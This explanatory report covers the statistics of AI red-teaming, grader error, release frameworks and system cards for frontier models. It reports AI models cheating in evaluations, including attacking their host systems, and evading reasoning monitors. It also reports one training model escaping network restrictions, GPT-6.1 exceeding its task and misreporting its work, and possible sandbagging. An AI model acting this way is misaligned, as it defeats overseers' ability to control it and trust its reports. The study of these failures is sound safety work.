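A simple model with two kinds of target also comes close to the Opus 4.5 series. Suppose that attacks on 60 per cent of the targets succeed 7.8 per cent of the time, while attacks on the other 40 per cent never succeed. Applying the formula to each group separately gives success against 4.7 per cent of all targets after one attempt, 33 per cent after ten and 60 per cent after a hundred, compared with measured rates of 4.7, 33.6 and 63 per cent. Differences in difficulty are therefore enough to explain the gap, though other mixtures would also fit, so this doesn't prove that 40 per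 cent of the targets are safe. More generally, when success rates vary between targets, the average chance of breaking a target in k independent tries can't exceed what the formula gives for the average rate.

A company deploying an agent can't work out its exposure to a persistent attacker from the success rate for a single attempt. It needs the rate measured over a realistic number of attempts and, if possible, the results for each scenario, because its own product may resemble the one where the attack succeeded.

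### When no attack succeeds

A rate of zero doesn't mean that attacks can't succeed. Testers can, however, calculate how high the true rate could be without making their clean result surprising. If the true rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives a 95 per cent upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

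For 0 successes in 300 attempts, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is 0.99 per cent. If the true rate were higher, testers would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no successes. Statisticians call the shortcut for estimating this bound, 3/n for n attempts, the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. A model that refuses all 520 could still comply with up to 0.57 per cent of such requests, or about one in 174.

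The result depends heavily on what the testers count as an attempt. With Auto Mode on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in ten attempts at each of 129 browser scenarios. Treating these as 1,290 independent attempts gives an upper bound of 0.23 per cent. But attempts at the same scenario are likely to succeed or fail together, so it is safer to count each scenario once. That gives 0 in 129, and an upper bound of 2.3 per cent on the chance that at least one of ten attempts at a similar scenario succeeds.

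Benchmark prompts are often related too, because designers write many of them from the same template. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family of related prompts and ρ measures how closely their results agree. With ten prompts to a family and ρ = 0.1, 300 prompts give about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the upper bound roughly doubles to 1.9 per cent. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a fuller statistical model where the overlap matters.

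Suppose a company reports finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours of testing. The formula's n can't be 1,000, because an hour isn't an independent attempt. A skilled tester chooses each prompt in light of the last reply, and members of a team share ideas and blind spots. Kaur argues that the whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains. With n = 1, the upper bound is 95 per cent, which excludes almost nothing. If five teams worked separately from scratch and also found none, the bound would be 45 per cent.

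Even that bound would apply only to how often campaigns of the same kind succeed, not to what a better method could find. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Searches that had failed by then without using it don't establish what it could find.

A long, unsuccessful search can still be good evidence that a model is acceptable if the searchers have shown that they can find weaknesses. Kaur suggests giving the same team a model with a known weakness, as a positive control, and measuring how often they find it. Suppose a team would succeed 90 per cent of the time against an unsafe model and 10 per cent of the time against an acceptable one. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely with the acceptable model as with the unsafe one. For a second team with success rates of 90 and 85 per cent, it is only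 one and a half times as likely, because that team breaks nearly every model it attacks. Both teams have the same success rate against the unsafe model, so testing them on that model alone can't distinguish them. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the result.

### How much a clean result should change anyone's mind

Kaur applies the same reasoning to benchmarks, comparing the hypothesis that a model produces harmful answers at some elevated rate p with the hypothesis that it does so at half that rate. The probability of a clean run under the elevated rate, divided by its probability under the lower one, is [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n, where n is the number of prompts. For AdvBench's 520 prompts and p = 1 per cent, the ratio is 0.07, so a clean run reduces the odds of the elevated rate by a factor of about 14. At p = 0.1 per cent the ratio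 is 0.77, so a clean run barely changes the odds.

The number of clean, independent prompts a tester needs therefore rises steeply as the harm becomes rarer.

| What the tester wants to show | Harm rate 1% | Harm rate 0.1% | Harm rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model this harmful would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds of elevated risk fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
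| The odds of elevated risk fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The last row matters to a regulator who considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If the regulator starts out thinking the two hypotheses are equally likely, the odds must fall a hundredfold before release makes sense.

Kaur checked eight public test suites, which contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a harm rate of 1 per cent, and none has enough to rule out 0.1 per cent. To show that one model is safer than another, testers need even more prompts, about 3,700 per model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent. With the eight suites, their chance is between 15 and 59 per cent.

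These results depend on harm rates that Kaur assumed rather than measured on the suites. One of the eight suites tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and another is a multiple-choice quiz. The audit is therefore useful mainly as a check on whether the suites are large enough. Still, its basic conclusion is hard to dispute. Testers can learn a lot about common failures from a few hundred prompts, but almost nothing about failures that occur once in 100,000 uses.

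Kaur also claims that a clean benchmark can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. For 520 prompts, this holds when the elevated rate is above 0.13 per cent. But Kaur acknowledges that a single failure can also be evidence of safety. At an elevated rate of 1 per cent, for example, testers would expect about five harmful answers from the riskier model, so seeing only one supports the safer hypothesis. A clean result outweighs a single failure that points towards danger only when the elevated rate is between about 0.13 and 0.27 per cent.

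All of this depends on the test prompts resembling those the model will receive in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were three times as similar to each other as to the queries. But ordinary queries are a poor guide to what attackers send, and there is no large public collection of real attacks to use for comparison.

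### Correcting for the grader

Somebody or something has to decide whether each attack succeeded, and for thousands of transcripts it is usually another model. Graders miss some real successes and raise false alarms over some failures. If a grader catches a share t of the true successes and wrongly flags a share f of the failures, then

observed rate = t × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

which rearranges to

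true rate = (observed rate − f) / (t − f)

If a grader catches 80 per cent of true successes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of failures, an observed success rate of 8 per cent implies a true rate of (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 4 per cent. In 1,000 attempts, 40 would be real successes, and the grader would catch 32 of them. It would also flag 48 of the 960 failures, so most of the 80 flagged transcripts would be false alarms.

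False alarms distort the results even more when one success in many tries counts as breaking a target. If a grader wrongly flags 5 per cent of failed attempts and its mistakes are independent, it has a 40 per cent chance of flagging at least one of ten failed attempts, in which case testers would record an unbroken target as broken. They can avoid this by having a person read every flagged success, which is practical when successes are rare.

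Using the same grader for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems succeed exactly half the time and the grader is right about 80 per cent of the transcripts from each. Because the grader makes different kinds of mistake on each system, the reported rates are 60 and 46 per cent. They also cite an older study in which two automated graders often mistook a safe style of answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. To compare models fairly, a developer would have to measure the grader's errors on each one, which Chouldechova and colleagues find jailbreak studies rarely do.

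Some developers choose whether their grader is more likely to overcount or undercount successful attacks. For its browser tests of Opus 4.5, Anthropic used a grader that catches nearly every success but raises some false alarms, so the reported rate is more likely to be too high than too low. In the later browser tests of Opus 5, a program checked whether the injected instruction had taken effect, which removes much of the need for judgement. Such a check works for actions like sending an email or deleting a file, but deciding whether an answer about chemistry is dangerous still takes expertise. A success rate also counts trivial and serious leaks equally unless someone grades their severity.

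### Models that recognise a test

Every calculation so far assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of real tasks, but recognises 90 per cent of tests and never misbehaves in those. Testers would see misbehaviour in 0.2 per cent of tests on average. In 300 tests, they would have about a 55 per cent chance of seeing none, in which case the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1 per cent, half the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would bring their estimate closer to 0.2 per cent, not to the true 2 per cent.

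Developers can count how often a model mentions that it may be in a test. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 did so in fewer than 10 per cent of about 1,800 automated investigations. Anthropic's system card records this as a rise from Opus 4.1, although VentureBeat reported a fall. Such counts probably understate how often models recognise tests, because a model may recognise one without mentioning it.

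Anthropic therefore also examined the model's internal workings, and concluded that a much less suspicious Opus 4.5 would have behaved only slightly worse than the one it observed. This is better evidence than a count of remarks, though it comes from the developer and depends on new tools.

Models don't always behave better when they recognize that they are being tested. VentureBeat quotes METR's finding that GPT-5 could sometimes identify the exact evaluation it was in and mostly seemed to use this to score better.

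### Models that cheat

Cheating can make a capability test overstate what a model can do. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, describes attempted cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. In these tests, a model has to hack into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters, within rules about what it may attack. AISI counts a model as cheating when it breaks those rules or goes outside the task to get the answer. Without being prompted to cheat, models searched the internet for solutions, probed the test software for the answer, and attacked systems other than the target, including the one they were running on.

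The Decoder gives the share of runs in which each model tried:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The ranking is uncertain. If the runs are independent, GPT-5.4's 67 cases in 475 runs are compatible with a true rate between about 11 and 17 per cent, so its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is weak evidence of a real difference. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and thinks that how a developer trains a model matters more. An automated monitor counted the cases and may have missed some, so AISI treats the figures as lower bounds.

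These rates also count attempts, not successful deception. AISI staff read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and as far as the institute knows, no model has cheated successfully in any result it has published. This assurance covers only cheating that staff can recognise. Reading transcripts also slows publication and may not be enough to make a test's results reliable. AISI cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as one that cheating significantly affected.

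Asking the models whether they cheated is not a reliable check. They didn't consistently admit to it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

In one case AISI accidentally set an impossible task. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. A capability test would count this run as a failure, although it reveals more about the model's behaviour than many successes would.

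Reward hacking rates vary far more in Gray Swan's tracker. iAfrica reports that across 25 scenarios the rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scenarios differ from AISI's, so the two sets of figures can't be combined. A developer comparing models on any capability test needs to know how many successes were genuine, because a model that cheats in most runs could outscore a more capable one.

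### What red teaming can prove

A clean result provides evidence about common failures, and testers can calculate in advance how much. For this reason, Kaur calls it an overcorrection to conclude, as some critics do, that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. These critics point out that testers choose the targets, graders make mistakes, models may recognise the test, and no feasible number of failed attacks can show that a rare catastrophe won't happen. Kaur accepts most of these criticisms.

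A single universal jailbreak refutes the claim that a model has none, although a thousand failed attacks can't establish that claim. The refutation doesn't require a representative sample, independent attempts or an estimate of the attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly exempt red teaming that serves as an "existence proof" from their criticisms. Its purpose is to find examples of bad behaviour, including kinds that nobody had thought to look for, which doesn't require measurement.

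A single flagged transcript may be a grader's mistake, so testers need to reproduce the result and have a person check it. If the chance of a false finding after those checks is 1 per cent, then by Kaur's calculation a model that can produce the harmful output is a hundred times as likely to yield the finding as one that can't. A clean benchmark result is only weak evidence that a model can't produce the output, because a model that produces it rarely would usually get a clean result too.

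What a red team can disprove depends on how the developer words the claim. One successful attack disproves "no attack works" but not "fewer than 1 per cent of attacks work". If exactly 1 per cent of attacks worked, 300 independent attempts would produce three successes on average, and seven or more only about 3 per cent of the time, so testers would need about seven successes before chance became an unlikely explanation. No number of successes could disprove "the model is adequately protected", because the claim is too vague.

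## Using the findings to decide on a release

Before releasing a model, a company has to make a judgment close to "the model is adequately protected", a claim that no test can refute. Safety frameworks break that judgment into smaller decisions that tests can inform. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks that twelve AI companies had published by December 2025. Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, and nine include conditions for halting a deployment.

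A company starts with threat modelling and writes a capability threshold for each route to severe harm it identifies. In biology and chemistry, for example, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it meaningfully helps people with a basic technical background to create known threats. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. Testers measure the model's capabilities to see which thresholds it reaches. Each threshold requires certain safeguards, and red-teamers attack those safeguards to see how well they hold. The company then decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model.

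Under this rule, a worrying capability result raises the standard that the safeguards have to meet, but doesn't block a release. By contrast, MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) describes how OpenAI's first framework gave each model a risk score that took its safeguards into account. OpenAI could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below. The later version rates capability separately, and OpenAI can release a model at the highest capability level if it concludes that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A company has less reason to understate a model's abilities when a high rating doesn't rule out a launch, but outsiders find it harder to tell whether the company has broken its own rule.

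### From test scores to a rating

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains step by step how OpenAI decided whether Astra had reached a High rating in biology and chemistry. OpenAI ran four tests of practical laboratory knowledge and compared the results with human experts' scores. Because Astra might refuse questions it could answer correctly, OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

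| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge gained from hands-on work | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, but would have passed only two without the adjustment for refusals. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High, and said that studies of people working in real laboratories might change its conclusion. The thresholds are rough. The one for unpublished protocols is the 80th percentile of just 12 scientists. The High threshold is about helping novices, and a model that answers written questions better than most of those scientists may still be of little help to a novice in a laboratory.

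For the Critical threshold, OpenAI used four tests of biological design. In one, Astra had to predict how small changes to a human protein would affect its function. Astra scored 0.40, below the test's threshold of 0.60, and it also missed the thresholds on the other three tests. OpenAI says three of the four test thresholds were difficult to set. It chose them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 external experts, and it expects to revise them.

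### Who decides, and what counts as enough

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models, receives a confidential report on the safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides. Under the 2023 plan, the board could veto the decision, and a Preparedness team supplied the reports. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that the Financial Times reported the team's disbandment in July 2026, while OpenAI says the team still exists.

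In 2025, Anthropic's policy left the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework requires a corporate governance body to approve a safety case before general release. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. At each company, insiders make the decision, and Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that they rely largely on the company's own tests.

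None of the three companies uses a number to define sufficient safeguards. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Anthropic's 2025 policy requires them to reduce it to "acceptable levels", and Google DeepMind requires an adequate safety case. METR found that xAI and Magic, a developer of coding models, rely much more heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Outsiders can check a benchmark result more easily, but a benchmark stops being useful once every new model passes it.

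All three companies' frameworks cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind's also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

At the end of 2025, METR listed all three companies as having conditions for halting both deployment and development. Under its framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model at the High threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risk. At the Critical threshold, it requires safeguards even during development. But the framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

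Anthropic has since dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The change came in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The argument for the change is that a pause by one company achieves little if a less careful rival carries on. The argument against it is that a company is most tempted to cut corners in a close race, which is when the new policy removes the obligation to pause.

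OpenAI's framework may change too. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the document, much of which dates from 2023. OpenAI still used the High and Critical thresholds in November.

### How OpenAI rated Astra Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In early August 2026, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it couldn't rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra. By 1 September, OpenAI was confident that Astra had reached the threshold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

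Astra's most impressive score, 100 per cent on ExploitBench, was among the weakest evidence of its abilities because it partly reflected memory. The benchmark requires a model to turn known flaws into working attacks. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw provided, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

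OpenAI's security experts then gave Astra a web browser and the core of an operating system to attack in a laboratory. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the work. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

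Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so the rating goes somewhat beyond what testers saw directly. Erring toward the higher rating seems right, since a High rating would have required only weaker safeguards.

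### Whether Astra's safeguards were enough

OpenAI had to protect against people misusing Astra and against Astra itself carrying out unauthorised attacks. For misuse, it first tested the model's refusals without classifiers. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison overstates Astra's advantage because OpenAI had designed the attacks to beat earlier models.

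Red-teamers next attacked the model and its other safeguards together. Old jailbreaks and systematic variations on them did not produce working attacks on the benchmark. Automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, which are based on how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocks and how much of the model's ability it preserves.

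Unlike the outside testers, the in-house attackers could read Astra's chain of thought and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, and one part of their search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. Some of their jailbreaks may not have met the severity criteria. Still, a company that relied only on the outside testers would have underestimated how vulnerable the model was to jailbreaks. OpenAI doesn't claim to have eliminated universal jailbreaks, and thinks some probably exist for any model of this kind. It aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort.

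The evidence about Astra's behaviour is mixed. OpenAI based a test on the Hugging Face break-in, giving models very difficult hacking tasks and tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. But UK AISI found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

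OpenAI's second layer of protection is a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. But when testers instructed Astra to evade such monitors, it sometimes succeeded, and it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating thoughts. OpenAI released Astra anyway, noting that it mostly evaded monitors when instructed to and that it broke security restrictions less often overall. This argument is reasonable for ordinary use but weaker for the rare case in which a model actually tries to hide something, which is when the monitor matters most.

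### Responses to a bad result

When red-teaming finds that a model falls short of the required standard, the company has several options. The easiest is to fix the problem and test again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's account of doing this with two models it released in November. After tests showed that the models resisted jailbreaks less well than before, the company adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. The change only partly solved the problem.

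If a model is hard to fix, a company can add a classifier. After automated red teaming found universal jailbreaks for the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI extended its safeguards to cover more of them. It also added classifiers that monitor patterns inside the model while it writes. When a pattern suggests that dangerous content is coming, the system pauses the answer and a separate check determines whether to block it. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of earlier models. The new safeguards also blocked some legitimate requests, which users could retry on a less capable model.

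Restricting access lets a company release a capability to some people before it trusts its safeguards enough to release it to everyone. OpenAI gave Astra first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying customers, but kept its strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Its Daybreak Blue programme gives vetted defenders an intermediate level of access. Defenders use demonstration attacks to check whether a flaw is serious. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 92 per cent of requests to build one with Daybreak Blue access, compared with 2.4 per cent for the ordinary version. Even with Daybreak Blue access, it fully completed only 3.5 per cent of requests in a broader test of advanced hacking.

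Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview and later did the same with the Mythos 5 models. This approach depends on vetting the users who get access. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes attackers who take over a trusted user's account, and OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security before they can use Daybreak Blue.

A delay gives a company time for the other responses. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that on 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on Astra until it met stricter security controls. OpenAI had also stopped some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It released Astra on 3 September. Outsiders can also influence the timetable, as the US government did when it asked for a limited preview of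 GPT-5.6.

The last option is to withhold the model altogether, which OpenAI did with Astra's successor.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced in late September that it would not. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". GPT-6.1 was less inclined than its predecessor to give up on hard tasks, and Mint reports that OpenAI had to choose between persistence and staying within permitted limits.

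OpenAI sets capability thresholds in three categories, none of which is about honesty or obedience, so the thresholds alone might not have stopped this release. OpenAI applied a separate standard for alignment, and outsiders can't easily tell how strict it is. Still, the decision is good evidence that a red-team finding can stop a commercially important launch even when no law or crossed threshold requires it.

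On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the time since September as a period for strengthening safeguards. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. The pause followed an incident on 20 September in which a different model, still in training, got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours.

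A day after the release, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's approach at each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protections against both misuse and misalignment after release. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI listed stricter monitoring, the adjusted refusals and stronger protection against unauthorised distillation, in which someone trains another model on GPT-6.2's outputs.

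These changes mostly concern the safeguards around the model. There is less evidence that the model's behaviour had improved. On most alignment tests, GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI had released in September. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and poor reporting was one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may well report on its work better than GPT-6.1 did, but a comparison with GPT-6 Astra can't establish that.

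Other findings also gave reasons for caution. GPT-6.2 showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It was also the first model OpenAI had released at the High threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. In September the company had placed GPT-6 Astra below that threshold. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting the rating, but doubts that its extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when most needed. He also argues that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the scores are less trustworthy when models recognise tests, and the models are getting harder to control.

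### When the tests no longer separate models

Thresholds work only if some models pass the tests and others fail. OpenAI retired its two main tests for High capability in cybersecurity because recent models had saturated them, and it is considering retiring two of the four biology tests for the same reason. A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a lower threshold, but it can't show how close the model is to the next one.

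A low score can also mislead. OpenAI dropped a test in which a model had to identify which one of five protein designs would bind to its target. The testers had not told the model how many designs were correct, but some interim versions of Astra worked it out from a setting whose name included "single_true". The final version of Astra scored zero on the same test, against 7.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that is not a good reason to conclude that Astra knows less biology.

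When tests fail in these ways, developers rely on human judgement instead. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed its own staff to help decide whether the model could replace a junior researcher. It also used judgement to place Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 below CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. Multiple-choice tests are bad at measuring the weaknesses that counted against Mythos 5.1 in that decision, such as its lack of original ideas.

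The best argument for judgement is that experts notice things a score leaves out. OpenAI's experts realised that Astra's first browser attack had succeeded against an incomplete copy. An automatic grader might have counted the attack as a full success. When one of Astra's answers earned full marks on a SecureBio test for the first time, expert reviewers doubted that the plan would be efficient or reliable in practice. Judgement also lets a company act before the evidence is complete. OpenAI tightened its controls in August, when it could say only that it couldn't rule out Critical.

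The case against relying on the judgment of employees and experts is that outsiders can't check the result. Employees know a model well from daily use, but they are judging their own company's product, often shortly before a launch that may affect their pay. Experts also disagree, as the chemists who assessed Anthropic's 5.1 models did. And if a company doesn't say in advance what result would change its mind, it can keep finding reasons why the latest model falls just short of the threshold. It would have much less freedom to do this if it wrote down, before testing, what it expected a model over the threshold to do, and it could still use the experts' knowledge. OpenAI's survey of 14 outside experts partly addresses these problems because people with less stake in the launch helped set the thresholds, but OpenAI still chose the tests and made the final rating.

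## Writing the findings into a system card

A developer that decides to release a model has to explain the decision to people who saw none of the testing. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* proposes a useful standard. An outside reader should be able to trace a measured behaviour to a safety claim, the claim to a safeguard, and the safeguard to an account of the remaining risk. If one of those links is missing, the reader has to take the company's judgement on trust, even if the card is candid and detailed.

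### What the newest cards report

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September 2026, makes most of these links for biological and chemical weapons. In tests, the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic therefore placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2, and gave it the same expanded biological safeguards as the Fable models.

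Opus 5.5 equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test in the card, so Anthropic temporarily set its classifiers to block requests with a wider safety margin. The classifiers therefore also block some harmless requests, as Anthropic acknowledged when it took the same step for Fable 5.1.

The Opus 5.5 card also reports failures. In long conversations, the model handled questions about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but it did worse on surveillance and influence operations. As an agent, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also helped with legitimate and borderline security work more often than the others, and the two results may have the same cause. Anthropic ran the agent tests without the extra safeguards included in the product, so they measure only the model itself.

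Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), instead highlights the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated audit of behaviour. Both results can be true, because the audit covers many kinds of misconduct across thousands of simulated scenarios, and a model can do well overall while doing badly at refusing malicious users. A customer worried about malicious users needs the result in the card.

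OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives more numbers, including two prompt-injection results that show improvements of very different sizes. In OpenAI's own automated tests, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent, so failures fell about eighteenfold. Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks selected from its own arena. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5 per cent, compared with 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, a roughly threefold drop.

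The internal test measures resistance per query and uses GPT-Red, the same kind of automated attacker that OpenAI uses in training. Gray Swan's figure is a better guide to what a persistent outsider could do. If the card had included only the internal result, the problem would have looked nearly solved.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November, opens with several unwelcome findings, including the drop in jailbreak resistance. The model also scored slightly lower than its predecessor on the biology tests for the High threshold. Mowshowitz worries that it may have recognised the tests and underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). A lower score could also be noise or a real loss of ability, so a card that reports a lower score should explain what testers did to rule out sandbagging.

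UK AISI published its own results for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

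UK AISI tested the models without the cyber safeguards that the public versions have, and describes the results as a minimum estimate of what the models can do. If the attempts are independent, 12 successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent on this network, but a better-equipped attacker might do more than the test measured.

The table compares the three models, using the developers' announcements and UK AISI's results as well as the cards.

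| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms tested | Weapons, hacking, AI research, misalignment, influence campaigns, prompt injection | Weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement, misalignment, violence, self-harm, prompt injection | Weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement, misalignment, jailbreaks |
| Hours or attempts | Thousands of simulated scenarios in the behaviour audit | 1,810 prompt injections; over 54,000 simulated coding tasks; about 200,000 GPU-hours in one part of the jailbreak search | 12 runs of UK AISI's Zero Energy test |
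| Named outside testers | METR, Frontier Design | Gray Swan, Irregular | UK AISI |
| Attack results | Prompt injection: similar to or better than Opus 5. No critical-severity jailbreak found | Prompt injection: 8.5% within 15 attempts | Jailbreak resistance fell before the fix |
| Safeguards | Off in agent tests | Off in the model's jailbreak tests; on in Gray Swan's test | Cyber safeguards off in UK AISI's test |
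| Failures admitted | Lowest refusal rate for malicious agent requests | Worked around warnings in 19% of test runs; sometimes evaded monitors | Left known obstacles out of work reports; evaded monitors better in some tests |
| Changes made | Wider safety margin in classifiers | Protections against newly found jailbreaks | Adjusted refusals of high-risk requests |

No row in the table supports a ranking, because the hours, attempts and simulated tasks measure different kinds of work and the two companies attacked their models in different ways. The table is more useful for deciding what to ask each developer.

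Google DeepMind spreads the same kind of information over several documents. It puts summaries in its model cards and full results in separate safety reports, such as the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, a later model card, refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for its safety policies and its approach to evaluation.

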